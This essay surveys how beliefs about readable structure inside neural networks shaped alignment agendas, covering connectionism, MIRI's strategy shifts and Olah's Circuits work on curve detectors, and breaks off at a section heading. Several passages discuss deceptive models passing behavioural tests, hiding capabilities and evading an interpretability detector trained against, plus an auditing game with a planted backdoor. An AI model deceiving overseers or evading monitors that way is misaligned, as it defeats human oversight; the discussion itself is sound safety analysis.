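# How Researchers' Beliefs About Structure Inside Neural Networks Shaped Alignment Research

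## Beliefs about network structure and the research they favour

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems act as their developers and users intend. Most of these systems are neural networks. Developers choose a network's general design and training procedure, but they do not write its behaviour line by line; training produces it. Since the 2010s, alignment researchers have disagreed about what training produces inside a network. Some expect parts that a person could find and read. Others expect a whole that cannot usefully be divided into parts, or structure that only machines or coarser methods could exploit. These beliefs affect which research people pursue, because few will spend years looking for parts that they do not believe exist.

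### What a network is, and why its weights do not explain it

A neural network consists of many simple units, called neurons, joined by connections. Each connection has a number, its weight. A neuron multiplies each input by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, and applies a simple rule to the sum to get its output. Suppose a neuron receives inputs of 2 and 3 over connections with weights of 0.5 and −1. The sum is −2, and under a common rule that replaces negative sums with zero, the neuron outputs 0. If the second input were 0, the neuron would output 1. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the network's final outputs on its training examples improve. The weights then stay fixed, while the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its final output, vary with the input.

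Anyone who holds a neural network's weights can compute its output for any input, measure each activation exactly and change any number partway through the calculation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this to a biologist knowing every reaction in every cell of a body, and point out that such knowledge does not guarantee understanding. They use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it and the physical implementation of that algorithm. People know a network's implementation almost completely but usually do not know its algorithm.

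Researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on modular addition, which is addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. The network learned a method based on the Fourier transform, a technique for rewriting quantities as combinations of waves, rather than adding and carrying as a person would. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) recounts that researchers understood this only in retrospect. The weights determined the method, but reading them as a list of numbers would not have revealed it.

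### Three kinds of research agenda

Researchers on the behavioural agenda judge and shape models through their inputs and outputs. They try to provoke bad behaviour and change the training when they find it. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the Stanford linguist Potts (2025) gives the example of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had begun to flatter its users extremely. People noticed the flattery in its answers, traced the causes by informal analysis, and fixed the problem with further training and a new system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). As far as the public knows, nobody had to find a weight or activation responsible for the flattery.

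That approach needs someone who can recognise a bad output. The oversight-based agenda looks for ways to supervise a model on work that people cannot fully check alone, often with the help of other AI systems. A reviewer faced with ten thousand lines of code might ask a second model to point out suspicious passages and then check only those, without reading any weights. This method assumes that judging a criticism is easier than finding the fault.

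The mechanistic agenda, usually called mechanistic interpretability, aims to explain a network's behaviour through the computations inside it. Its ambitious form is reverse engineering, which Sharkey and colleagues divide into three steps. Researchers break the network into simpler components, form hypotheses about what each component does, and test those hypotheses. If a test fails, they revise the hypotheses or divide the network differently. A less demanding approach starts from a human concept and searches the activations for it, for instance with a probe, a simple classifier that detects whether some piece of information is present. A probe can succeed without anyone knowing how the rest of the network works.

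These agendas overlap. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) calls the contrast between behavioural and mechanistic work misleading at best, since people who study internals routinely switch off a component and watch what happens to the output. But the agendas rest on different assumptions. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), mechanistic interpretability is guided by the belief that networks' mechanisms can be described in a way people can understand. Testers don't need to hold this belief to try to provoke a model into misbehaving.

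### Older arguments about what networks contain

In the 1980s, connectionists, who modelled the mind with neural networks, had to decide how a network should represent concepts. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) argued for representing each item as a pattern of activity over many units, with each unit taking part in many patterns, rather than the more obvious scheme of giving each concept its own unit. One advantage was that the network could generalise. For example, storing the fact that chimpanzees like onions slightly changes the weights on all the active units. Because the patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas overlap, this also strengthens the association between gorillas and liking onions. The drawback is that nobody can point to where the network stores a particular fact, because every weight helps to store many facts.

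Hinton and colleagues also worked out why units with vague meanings can together form a precise code. In their example, n units record the position of a dot on a plane. Each unit switches on when the dot is inside its circular zone of radius r, and the zones overlap. As the dot moves along a line, the pattern of active units changes whenever the dot crosses the edge of a zone. The line cuts every zone whose centre lies within r of it, so the number of distinguishable positions grows in proportion to n·r. In a space of k dimensions, it grows in proportion to n·rᵏ⁻¹. With six dimensions, doubling the radius therefore makes the code 2⁵ = 32 times as accurate, although each unit is less specific. An efficient network may therefore be one in which an observer can learn little from any individual neuron. The code works only if few features are present at once. The same condition applies to the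 much later idea of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap.

Hinton and colleagues expected separate modules for very different kinds of thing, such as mental images and sentence structures, with distributed patterns inside each module. In their words, representations would be "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". Someone who believes this should expect to find the modules more easily than smaller parts inside them.

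In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thought needs a kind of structure that connectionist models lacked. They compared two machines that infer A from "A and B". One writes expressions on a tape, and its expression "A&B" contains the expression "A", so a single rule (from anything of the form P&Q, write P) covers every case. The other is a network in which a node labelled "A&B" excites a node labelled "A". Unlike its label, the node has no parts, and the network would run the same way under any other labels. Spreading the node over many neurons would not help, since those neurons need not mean anything by themselves. Fodor and Pylyshyn used this difference to explain why anyone who can understand "John saw Mary" can also understand "Mary saw John". A symbolic system has this regularity automatically. They concluded that networks could at best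 be the hardware on which a symbolic mind runs.

Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote about the human mind and left open whether anyone could read a trained network. They did, however, separate behaviour from its explanation. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) illustrates this distinction with a language of only four sentences: a relates to a, a to b, b to a, and b to b. A system could handle all four by combining symbols for a, b and the relation, or by storing a list of four unanalysed items, which is probably the most efficient solution for so small a language. An observer who sees only correct answers cannot tell which method the system uses.

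Researchers still disagree about how far modern networks have closed the behavioural gap. In 2023, the psychologist Brenden Lake and the linguist Marco Baroni trained a network to translate invented words into strings of coloured discs. Goodale and Mascarenhas re-examined that network and found that it struggled with rules even slightly outside its training data. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) finds that the evidence for large language models is more positive and that the gap with human behaviour is smaller than ever. Neither result settles whether such a model contains anything like the symbols for a and b.

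Statisticians had a related disagreement about whether one needs to look inside a model at all. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, described two cultures. By his estimate, 98% of statisticians assumed a simple model of how nature produced their data and then interpreted its coefficients. The other 2% treated nature's mechanism as unknown, used whatever algorithm predicted best, including neural networks, and judged it on fresh data. Breiman sided with the minority and thought an opaque model could still yield knowledge. On records of 155 hepatitis patients, a conventional regression misclassified 17.4% of cases and made variables 7 and 11 look most important. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, misclassified 12.3%. To learn what the forest relied on, Breiman scrambled one variable at a time and measured how much the error rose. This singled out variables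 12 and 17, either of which alone carried nearly all the predictive power. This behavioural method succeeded in teaching Breiman about hepatitis, but an alignment researcher wants to know about the model itself, including what it would do on inputs that nobody has tried.

### Four questions in one

"Black box or mechanism?" sounds like a single question. It contains at least four, and a person can answer yes to some and no to others:

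1. Does the network compute through separable parts?
2. Can researchers find the parts?
3. Can a person understand them?
4. Will this still hold for more capable models, or for models that deceive?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a general reason to expect some structure in neural networks. A network that does well on new inputs must have learned regularities in its training data, and regularities make it possible to describe something more briefly than by listing everything it does. A network trained on randomised data can memorise it but has nothing general to learn. This is a good argument against the view that a capable network has no structure, but a weaker argument that it is made of distinct parts. One of their own examples is a pendulum, whose motion can be summarised by an equation and a starting position, but the equation doesn't list the pendulum's components. They also grant that a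 network may sometimes rely on memorised answers or a collection of faulty rules of thumb.

Even if a network has distinct parts, researchers still have to work out how to divide it into them. Sharkey and colleagues report that the obvious divisions work poorly. Single neurons are often polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, have the same problem, and whole layers seem too coarse. Newer tools such as sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few features from a large learned dictionary, produce finer or coarser features depending on the experimenter's settings.

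Two dictionaries that disagree count against a method only if there is one right answer to find, and researchers dispute whether there is. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the real level, and the decomposition that helps to control outputs need not be the one that helps to detect deception. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that each network has a single underlying explanation of its behaviour, though they agree that the most useful account of it varies with the reader's purpose. A separate worry is that an account of one network may not apply to another trained on the same data. Breiman trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data from different random starting weights and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal error, each giving a different picture of the data.

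Researchers may still not understand a model after they have found its parts. Breiman's random forests are a clear example, because all their parts are visible. Each tree is a series of simple tests that anyone could follow, but the combined vote of a hundred trees is hard to understand. Breiman gave a single decision tree an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and a forest an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. On a letter recognition task, the forest cut the error from 12.4% to 3.4%.

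Another possible obstacle to understanding networks is what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which a model's computation depends on but no explanation could make intelligible to a human. They conjecture that humans can understand most of what matters in such a system, and call this the weak principle of explanatory optimism, but offer no argument for it. They say a convincing disproof should make researchers in the field consider working on something else. Potts addresses a milder worry, that faithful explanations grow with the systems they explain until they are useless. He replies that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists study despite the difficulty. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the task is hopeless in principle, but it does not quite meet the objection, because perfect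 access to the weights does not make a faithful explanation any shorter.

An algorithm recovered from a small transformer that adds numbers is evidence about that transformer, but how much it shows about a system that writes software for days is a matter of opinion. A deceptive model that behaves well under test and badly elsewhere would pass the checks that the behavioural agenda relies on, which is a reason to want access to its internals even for someone who doubts that interpretability will succeed. Potts expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise and the situations grow more adversarial, and he would invest in interpretability to prepare for that. But a method that reads honest models correctly might misread a deceptive one. Williams and colleagues list detecting deception from internals among the field's open problems, and add that it is unclear what states a model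 must have before it can lie at all.

People can reject reverse engineering for different reasons. Someone who expects a network to have distinct parts, but doubts that humans could understand them, might try to build explanations for machines to use. Someone who doubts that such parts exist has more reason to study large patterns of activity, or outputs alone.

### An illustration: when evidence changes beliefs but not plans

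Suppose, using invented numbers, that a year of behavioural work is certain to yield a benefit of 1. A year of reverse engineering yields 5 if networks are readable, meaning that all four questions have favourable answers, and 0 otherwise. If p is the probability that networks are readable, reverse engineering yields 5p on average, so it is the better choice when p is above 0.2.

Before seeing the evidence, two research groups assign different probabilities, called priors, to networks being readable. The optimists start at 0.5 and do reverse engineering, while the sceptics start at 0.05 and do behavioural work. Both then see a result that is three times more likely if networks are readable than if they are not. Under Bayes' rule, each group multiplies its odds by three, so the optimists go from 1:1 to 3:1, or 0.75, and the sceptics go from 1:19 to 3:19, or 0.136. A second result of the same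 strength multiplies the odds by three again.

| | Optimists' p | Value of reverse engineering to them | Sceptics' p | Value of reverse engineering to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.50 | 2.50 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| After one finding | 0.75 | 3.75 | 0.136 | 0.68 |
| After two findings | 0.90 | 4.50 | 0.32 | 1.61 |

After the first finding, both groups update correctly and the sceptics nearly triple their estimate, but nobody changes projects. After the second, the sceptics should switch. An outsider who watched only the projects would conclude that the first result had no effect and the second was decisive, although the two were equally strong evidence. Likewise, a finding three times more likely if networks are unreadable would lower the optimists' estimate from 0.5 to 0.25, which is still above the threshold. They would leave the field only after a second such finding lowered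 it to 0.1. So an agenda that stays the same after a striking result does not prove that its researchers ignored the result.

The second finding counts this much only if it is independent of the first. Two papers that apply the same method to the same model could both be wrong for the same reason, so the sceptics would be right to give the second less weight. The threshold also depends on the payoffs. A sceptic who thought success was worth 10 would have a threshold of 0.1, and the first finding would have been enough.

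The effect of a finding also depends on which of the four questions it bears on. Someone who gives each question a two-in-three chance of a favourable answer, assuming favourable answers to those before it, has a p of (2/3)⁴, or about 0.198, just below the threshold. Proof that networks compute through separable parts would raise it to about 0.30 and change the choice. Another person might already be sure that the parts exist and can be found and understood, but give only a 0.05 chance that any of this holds in a deceptive model. The same proof would leave that person's p at 0.05, so they would have no reason to change their choice.

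Real groups can also split their effort, which the example does not allow. If Potts's livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on massive adversarial testing for now while also making a serious long-term investment in interpretability. When a group divides its effort this way, a change of belief may first appear as a shift in budget or staff, well before anyone announces a new agenda.

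## MIRI: unreadable networks as a reason to avoid them

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It first aimed to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003, according to MIRI's 2024 strategy update. Its leaders regard trained neural networks as opaque, which others who share that view have taken as a reason to study networks' internals. MIRI instead worked first on mathematical theory and then on an alternative to the usual way of training AI. Since 2023 it has worked mainly on persuading governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human systems.

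### Theory first, then a transparent alternative

From 2013 MIRI's main research was agent foundations, the mathematical study of systems that reason and pursue goals. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) started from the prospect of a system that would be smarter than the best human brains in practically every field and could devise its own strategies for gaining control. Few of the problems MIRI chose were specific to neural networks. For example, it studied how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved, and how to describe an agent that is part of the world it reasons about.

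MIRI's *2018 Update*, written in the voice of its executive director, Nate Soares, called the purpose of this work "deconfusion". Soares gave the example that the best mathematicians of 1700 could not say what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation, while a student today can learn concepts that make the question manageable. He thought people were similarly confused about "optimization" and about "aiming" an AI at a task.

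Opacity was one reason MIRI did not work on ordinary networks instead. MIRI's sense was that even great progress in making current systems robust would leave an artificial general intelligence (AGI) built on similar principles "too opaque to align in practice". Soares also had a reason that would apply even to a perfectly readable network. Training might produce a system that pursues something other than what its developers rewarded, just as evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans use birth control.

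The *2018 Update* also announced research that MIRI had begun in 2017. The boldest part was a search for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization", designed from the start to be transparent. These would be an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights in small steps. MIRI wanted them to be as widely applicable as gradient descent, though not necessarily as fast or easy to use. Soares warned that they would not be used to classify pictures of cats any time soon.

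Soares used interval arithmetic to show how such a discovery might be valuable without making AI more powerful. An ordinary square-root program takes a single number, while an interval program takes a lower and an upper bound on that number, say 3.9 and 4.1, and returns bounds on the square root, about 1.97 and 2.03. The interval program is no faster, but its user knows how large the error can be.

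Soares thought it just as plausible that the work would speed up AI capabilities, so MIRI kept the technical details private. Outsiders therefore had little information when MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported that the project had "largely failed". Two years earlier, Soares had written that nobody on the team expected the research to end soon. By 2020, neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to make it their main work, partly because it was moving slowly and they thought AGI might arrive before it could matter. Soares could not tell whether the team had carried out the research badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left and some tried to rescue the project, while work on agent foundations continued.

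The failure is weak evidence that a transparent alternative to neural networks is hard to find, because a small team working for about three years would probably have failed even if one existed.

### Asking a model to write down its thoughts

MIRI's next public experiment used language models, which it had been trying to avoid. In November 2021 it offered $1.2 million in prizes for the Visible Thoughts Project, which would test whether a language model becomes more understandable when it learns to write out its thinking as it works (MIRI, 2021). The model would learn from text adventures, in which a player types actions and a "dungeon master" describes what happens next. People would write the story and, at each step, about 250 words of the dungeon master's thoughts.

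In MIRI's sample story, the player is a new student at a magical academy who hears a shout but learns nothing else about it. In the accompanying thoughts, the shout comes from Morven, a fire mage who has just found a zombie, and the player's roommate will recognise the voice without knowing why Morven shouted. MIRI planned to retrain a model such as GPT-3 on about a hundred such stories, so that it would predict the thoughts from the story so far, and then the next piece of story from the thoughts.

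MIRI wanted an untrained observer to be able to read the thoughts and predict where the story was going. It also wanted to be able to change the story by editing the thoughts. The second test matters more, because if changing the thoughts doesn't change the story, they are only a commentary on it. But a model could pass both tests whatever internal process produced the thoughts. MIRI called this approach less ambitious than the Circuits project, in which Chris Olah's team was looking for readable parts inside networks, which it believed existed. MIRI added that it had said for years that research like Olah's "deserves all possible dollars that can be productively spent on it".

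Soares had little hope for alignment plans that rely on AIs having human-readable thoughts, but he still wanted evidence about how far current systems could manage this. The project was also a way to find people who could run projects with little help from MIRI's leaders.

The full dataset would have taken about 30 million words and 20 years of authors' time. MIRI first offered $20,000 for each of the first ten stories, plus $1 million for the first batch of a hundred. By March 2023 it was paying $10 a step, or $10,000 for a full story of a thousand steps, and that October it stopped recruiting writers. MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced the end of the project. MIRI had neither the dataset nor an organisation to build it, and a dataset that would have been useful in 2022 was not necessarily useful two years later. The newsletter reported no test of the hypothesis, so the outcome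 is evidence about MIRI's ability to run such a project and about the pace of the field, but not about whether a model's written thoughts can be trusted.

### Two claims in "AGI Ruin"

In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Yudkowsky gave dozens of numbered reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. He made two different claims in those about interpretability.

The first is that people cannot read networks. Yudkowsky wrote that "we've got no idea what's actually going on inside the giant inscrutable matrices", meaning the large tables of numbers that make up a network. In Yudkowsky's view, graphs of which words a model attends to don't show whether it was planning to kill us, and the thoughts behind the numbers are very likely too alien to translate into human ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture nearly the opposite, that humans can understand most of what matters in such a system. Both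 sides assert their view more than they argue for it.

The second claim is that reading networks would not make them safe. Suppose researchers find that a moderately capable system is planning to kill everyone. They can refuse to run it, but they still do not know how to build a more capable system without such a plan. Yudkowsky expects that a less careful company will build its own system a couple of years later.

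Developers also cannot train the bad thoughts away, because, in Yudkowsky's words, "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". If a detector raises an alarm when a model plans to deceive its users, and training penalises the model at every alarm, the model can avoid the penalty by no longer planning deception or by planning it in a form that the detector misses. Training rewards both equally.

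Discoveries about features and circuits are evidence about the first claim, but they have little bearing on the second, which concerns how much readable networks would help, not how likely they are. Someone could be certain that every network can be read and still agree with Yudkowsky that this would not be enough.

The second claim also has weak points. A warning is nearly useless only if nobody can stop the less careful company, so it would be much more useful under an enforced international agreement. The problem with detectors is also worst when developers train directly against them. Developers who use a detector only as a final check avoid most of this problem, although some of it returns if they keep retraining the model until the detector stops flagging it.

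*AGI Ruin* also argues that researchers cannot rely on studying behaviour alone, because an AI that understands its situation can choose its outputs to deceive them, including about how capable it is.

Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' summary, they hold that developers grow AI systems like organisms rather than engineer them like machines. In the book's online supplement, the page *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* answers "No." It says that understanding what AIs think would be "enormously helpful" for alignment, but that being able to read a mind does not automatically let you shape it as you like.

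### Whether anything more readable exists

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn argued in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023) that building AI from something easier to read than neural networks is probably not a real option. Every generally intelligent animal has a brain made of huge numbers of simple connected units. Programmers spent decades hand-designing systems for translation and image recognition, and neural networks overtook those systems within a few years. General intelligence may therefore require something like a network.

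1a3orn further argued that today's networks are the easiest to study of all those known to be possible. Brains work through pulses that arrive at different times, and in a brain-like physical device, even reading the strength of one connection could take a major effort. A digital network performs its operations in a fixed order, and researchers can copy and inspect every number in it.

1a3orn also attributed most of the difficulty of understanding neural networks to their subject matter. A model that predicts all kinds of human writing must represent an enormous range of things. Any other system that predicted text as well as GPT-4 would have to represent them too, so 1a3orn expected it to be about as hard to understand.

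The argument from nature is the weakest of these. Evolution works by small changes and cannot plan ahead, so engineers may still be able to build designs that never evolved. The argument about subject matter is stronger, but it does not show that structure is irrelevant. If two programs store the same facts, one that keeps each fact in a labelled place is much easier to check than one that spreads each fact across millions of weights.

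A defender of MIRI could also reply that if reverse engineering ever succeeds completely, it will produce a readable program that does the network's job, and people could in principle have written that program directly. But they might never have found it without training the network first. MIRI's failed search is the most relevant evidence, and it slightly favours 1a3orn. 1a3orn did not present the conclusion as good news, since the lack of a better option does not make networks easier to read.

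By 2024 Soares and Yudkowsky no longer placed their hopes in a more readable kind of AI. According to a footnote in MIRI's strategy update, both believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of ability. They preferred to enhance human intelligence first, for instance by uploading minds to computers, and then let the smarter people work on alignment.

### How much counts as "no idea"

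Critics objected that Yudkowsky ignored published findings when he said "no idea." 1a3orn listed several. Researchers had fully reverse-engineered some small networks, found neurons that responded to Pokémon or to Catholicism, edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and redirected a maze-solving program by changing a single activation. The work on Pokémon and Catholicism neurons came out about a year before *AGI Ruin*.

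The post *Deep neural networks are not opaque* raised a different objection, based on physics-style theory. It summarised a textbook by Roberts, Yaida and Hanin that treats a network somewhat as physicists treat a gas, which they describe by temperature and pressure instead of atom by atom. The textbook considers all the networks that could result from different random starting weights. It begins with infinitely wide layers, where the mathematics is simpler, and then corrects for finite width. The resulting equations show how the starting weights and the learning method affect errors on new data. The theory does explain how networks learn, but it describes a whole family of networks, so it cannot reveal whether a particular network is planning something.

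MIRI's fullest answer is in the book's supplement, which acknowledges at least one finding in detail. In 2024, many language models answered incorrectly when asked whether 9.9 or 9.11 was bigger. The research lab Transluce recorded which sentences most strongly activated each position in a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, and trained a second model to summarise the patterns in English. When the small model wrongly chose 9.11, some of its strongest activations were associated with dates, Bible verses and the September 11 attacks. In a list of dates or verses, 9.11 comes after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model answered correctly.

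Yudkowsky "started applauding, hard" because he had never before seen anyone find a specific influence inside a language model and remove it to fix a mistake. The supplement adds that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program. Its standard for full understanding is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, whose engineers could explain exactly what every number meant. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that interpretability had achieved less than a thousandth of that understanding. They guessed that the field had come between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to being able to handle AI's major problems.

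Yudkowsky's "no idea" was literally false when he wrote it, and the supplement's position is easier to defend. But the supplement's numbers are guesses, as it acknowledges for the thousandth figure. The Deep Blue standard may also be too strict, since biologists treat diseases without knowing what every molecule does. Nobody knows what fraction of a network people would have to understand to catch a dangerous plan, so nobody can say how far short the field is.

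The supplement also says that about ten years earlier MIRI advised a major foundation to spend a billion dollars on interpretability if it could find a way, and that MIRI would still give that advice. So MIRI did not think interpretability was worthless, even though it chose to work on other things. It thought that outsiders with conventional credentials could do interpretability research well, and that funders could judge the results more easily than MIRI's theory.

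### What changed MIRI's mind

In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It now sought an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, gave three main reasons for the change. MIRI had less hope that anyone would solve alignment in time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. The public and policymakers had also responded better to warnings about extinction than MIRI had predicted. For example, Yudkowsky's March 2023 *TIME* article calling for a worldwide moratorium was the most-read page on the magazine's website for a week.

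None of these is a discovery about what networks contain. The GPT models were evidence of what networks could do. They suggested that developers might reach AGI with few or no new ideas, which left less time to find an alternative and made it more likely that the first dangerous systems would be opaque. In an autumn 2023 poll, most MIRI researchers expected AGI within ten years, and the median forecast was nine years. The *2018 Update* had reported only "significant uncertainty and disagreement" about timing, so the poll cannot show how far their forecasts had moved.

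MIRI's other changes of direction follow the same pattern. It began the 2017 research because it had new ideas, more money and a use for engineers, and because many of its staff were alarmed at how fast machine learning was advancing. It gave up that research because the work was going badly and time seemed short. Shorter timelines and its own failures explain MIRI's history much better than any interpretability result does.

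The findings that critics cited covered small networks or small parts of large ones and did not address Yudkowsky's second claim, so MIRI was not necessarily ignoring evidence. But its position is hard to test, because even finding many more readable circuits in today's models would not refute it.

Lisa Thiergart of MIRI drew a different conclusion from the same events and dissented from the new priorities in a footnote to the January announcement. Thiergart thought that MIRI's greater advantage beyond the short term was in research, and wanted it to hire more empirical researchers and produce technical work that could support safety standards.

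## The Circuits project: reading an image network neuron by neuron

Chris Olah, who led the Clarity team at OpenAI, believed that with enough effort people could turn a neural network into readable code, whereas MIRI's leaders expected networks to stay opaque. Evan Hubinger (2019) recorded Olah's belief in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* after long exchanges with him. Hubinger warned that the post was only his interpretation, but Olah commented that it was "a pretty accurate description of my present views" and gave his colleagues much of the credit for the ideas.

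Hubinger compared the process to running a compiler in reverse. A compiler turns a readable program into machine instructions, and Olah hoped to recover a readable program from a network's weights. The program might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, but it would be faithful to the network. Gabriel Goh of the Clarity team explained in the comments that "faithful" meant the readable version could replace the original with no loss of accuracy. Researchers could still round weights or delete those that made no difference.

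Olah's optimism came from experience more than theory. In his work, networks seemed to learn meaningful features, and in 2013 many people thought it was impossible to really understand a vision model. He also wrote that he was "probably more motivated by aesthetics than optimism", so his choice of research did not depend only on how likely he thought it was to succeed.

### Four uses for a readable network

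Olah valued auditing most among these benefits. Developers would inspect a model before releasing it and, if it had learned something dangerous, discard it and try again. The Clarity team measured its progress with an auditing game. One researcher alters a network, for instance so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher uses interpretability tools to find the change without looking at the network's mistakes. The game tests whether the tools find problems reliably or only by luck. It does not test them on networks that actively conceal problems, and Hubinger expected auditing to help only as long as networks were not doing this. About a year later, the AI researcher Daniel Filan, reviewing the post, was still asking how well the auditors had done.

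The second benefit was deliberate design, in which developers use their understanding of a network to improve it. Olah acknowledged that this was far off. His team had found a cluster of neurons that detect curved surfaces in three dimensions, and concluded that adding neurons there might help. Meanwhile, someone else had added many layers, tried a dozen other changes and produced a much better network.

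Third, trainers could give a model feedback on how it reached an answer. Olah and his coauthors had already warned that a model might learn to fool the tool that inspects it. Yudkowsky later made this a central objection in *AGI Ruin*.

The last benefit was "microscope AI", a term that Nick Cammarata of the Clarity team coined. People would train a model to predict data, read what it had learned, and act on that knowledge themselves instead of letting an AI act for them. A microscope version of Google Translate, for example, would give its users the knowledge of language inside it rather than translations. Olah agreed that microscopes would probably not be competitive with AI agents. Filan suggested the board game Go as a test. Players had learned a lot from the moves of strong Go programs, but Filan knew of nothing new that anyone had learned about Go by looking inside one.

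### A prediction about more capable models

Olah also drew a graph of how easy models would be to interpret as they became more capable. The curve starts high, because anyone can read the coefficients of simple models such as linear regression. It then dips because, Olah theorized, weak networks cannot express the concepts they need and rely on confused ones instead. With more capacity, the concepts become clearer and the curve rises again. He gave the example of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014 that was easier to interpret than the older and less accurate AlexNet. He expected the rise to continue until about human level, after which the concepts would stay crisp but become increasingly alien. When a commenter asked where the Go program AlphaGo Zero would fall on the graph, Olah said he could only speculate, but he hoped that people could still understand its abstractions with effort.

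This belief was easier to test than MIRI's. Researchers could take a series of increasingly accurate networks, all below human level, and measure how well people understand the neurons in each. If Olah was right, the scores should rise with accuracy. The predicted decline at the end of the curve is harder to test, because low scores on a superhuman model could mean either that its concepts are alien or that the tools are poor. Low scores in the middle of the curve would also be ambiguous, because a network might have clear concepts but spread each one over many neurons, and a test of single neurons would miss them. Filan made a related point about people, whose concepts are easy for them to understand but hard for neuroscientists to recover from the wiring of the brain.

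### Three claims about features and circuits

In March 2020 the team published its case in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the first article in a series on the Circuits project in Distill, an online journal Olah had helped found. The series concentrated on InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, including more than a hundred breeds of dog. Distill's introduction to the series (2020) proposed going through the network's neurons one by one, since there were only about 10,000 and a group could manage that number.

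*Zoom In* made three claims:

1. Features are the fundamental units of neural networks, and people can study and understand them. A feature is a direction in a layer's activations, meaning a weighted combination of neurons, and is often just one neuron.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different models trained on different tasks. The team called this universality.

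Olah and colleagues labelled the claims speculative and compared them to three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, and the third was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues wanted claims that an experiment could refute. For example, anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will do.

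### How the team found, tested and rebuilt curve detectors

The team's most thorough study covered ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1 that each seemed to detect curves at a different angle. The network had been trained only to name the objects in photographs, not to find curves.

The first evidence came from feature visualisation, in which a program starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels in small steps to make a chosen neuron respond more strongly. For these neurons the result was always a curve, even when the researchers pushed the program to produce varied images. The photographs that activated the neurons most also contained curves.

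A neuron's strongest responses might be misleading, so Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, examined one neuron across its whole range of responses. Cammarata labelled more than 800 image patches by hand without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded to them. The strongest responses were reliably to curves, but the neuron responds to only 11% of patches, and usually weakly. The team therefore weighted each level of response by how often it occurs, and found that curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's output. They attributed the other 45% to noisy images and labelling errors, and did find faint curves that Cammarata had missed. But 45% is large enough to leave some room for the neuron to have a second function when it responds weakly.

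The researchers also rotated photographs and found that as one neuron's response faded, the next neuron's grew, so together the ten covered every angle. They drew artificial curves, and some produced responses 24 standard deviations above average. They also found a weakness, since barely visible changes to the drawings could shift a response by several standard deviations.

Next they read the weights. Each curve detector takes input from simpler curve detectors in the layer before, through a grid of weights for different positions in the image. The positive weights form a curve. At each point along it, a small piece of curve running in the right direction excites the neuron, while one running the opposite way suppresses it. Neurons in later layers that take input from the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and other shapes made of curves.

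Finally, Olah tried to build the curve detectors himself. He wrote a short program that set the weights of an empty network according to the team's theory, without copying the originals. The rebuilt network has hundreds of neurons in five layers and about 50,000 parameters. Its edge detectors feed line detectors, and lines combine into rough curves and then into full ones. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reported that the rebuilt neurons responded much like the originals across a range of angles and radii. Rohin Shah of DeepMind noted in the *Alignment Newsletter* that, unlike the originals, they did not handle varied colours and textures well. Shah also explained that people could understand so many weights because most of the neurons are rotated copies of one another, which cuts the work by a factor of about 50.

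The rebuilt network is the best evidence from the project, because the researchers could not have written working weights from patterns they had only imagined in pictures. It probably falls short of Goh's standard for a faithful copy, since losing the tolerance for colour and texture would likely make the whole network less accurate. The work was also slow, and the team spent months on curve detectors that it had expected to take a week, although its members said they had understood the basics at first glance.

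### From a car detector to superposition

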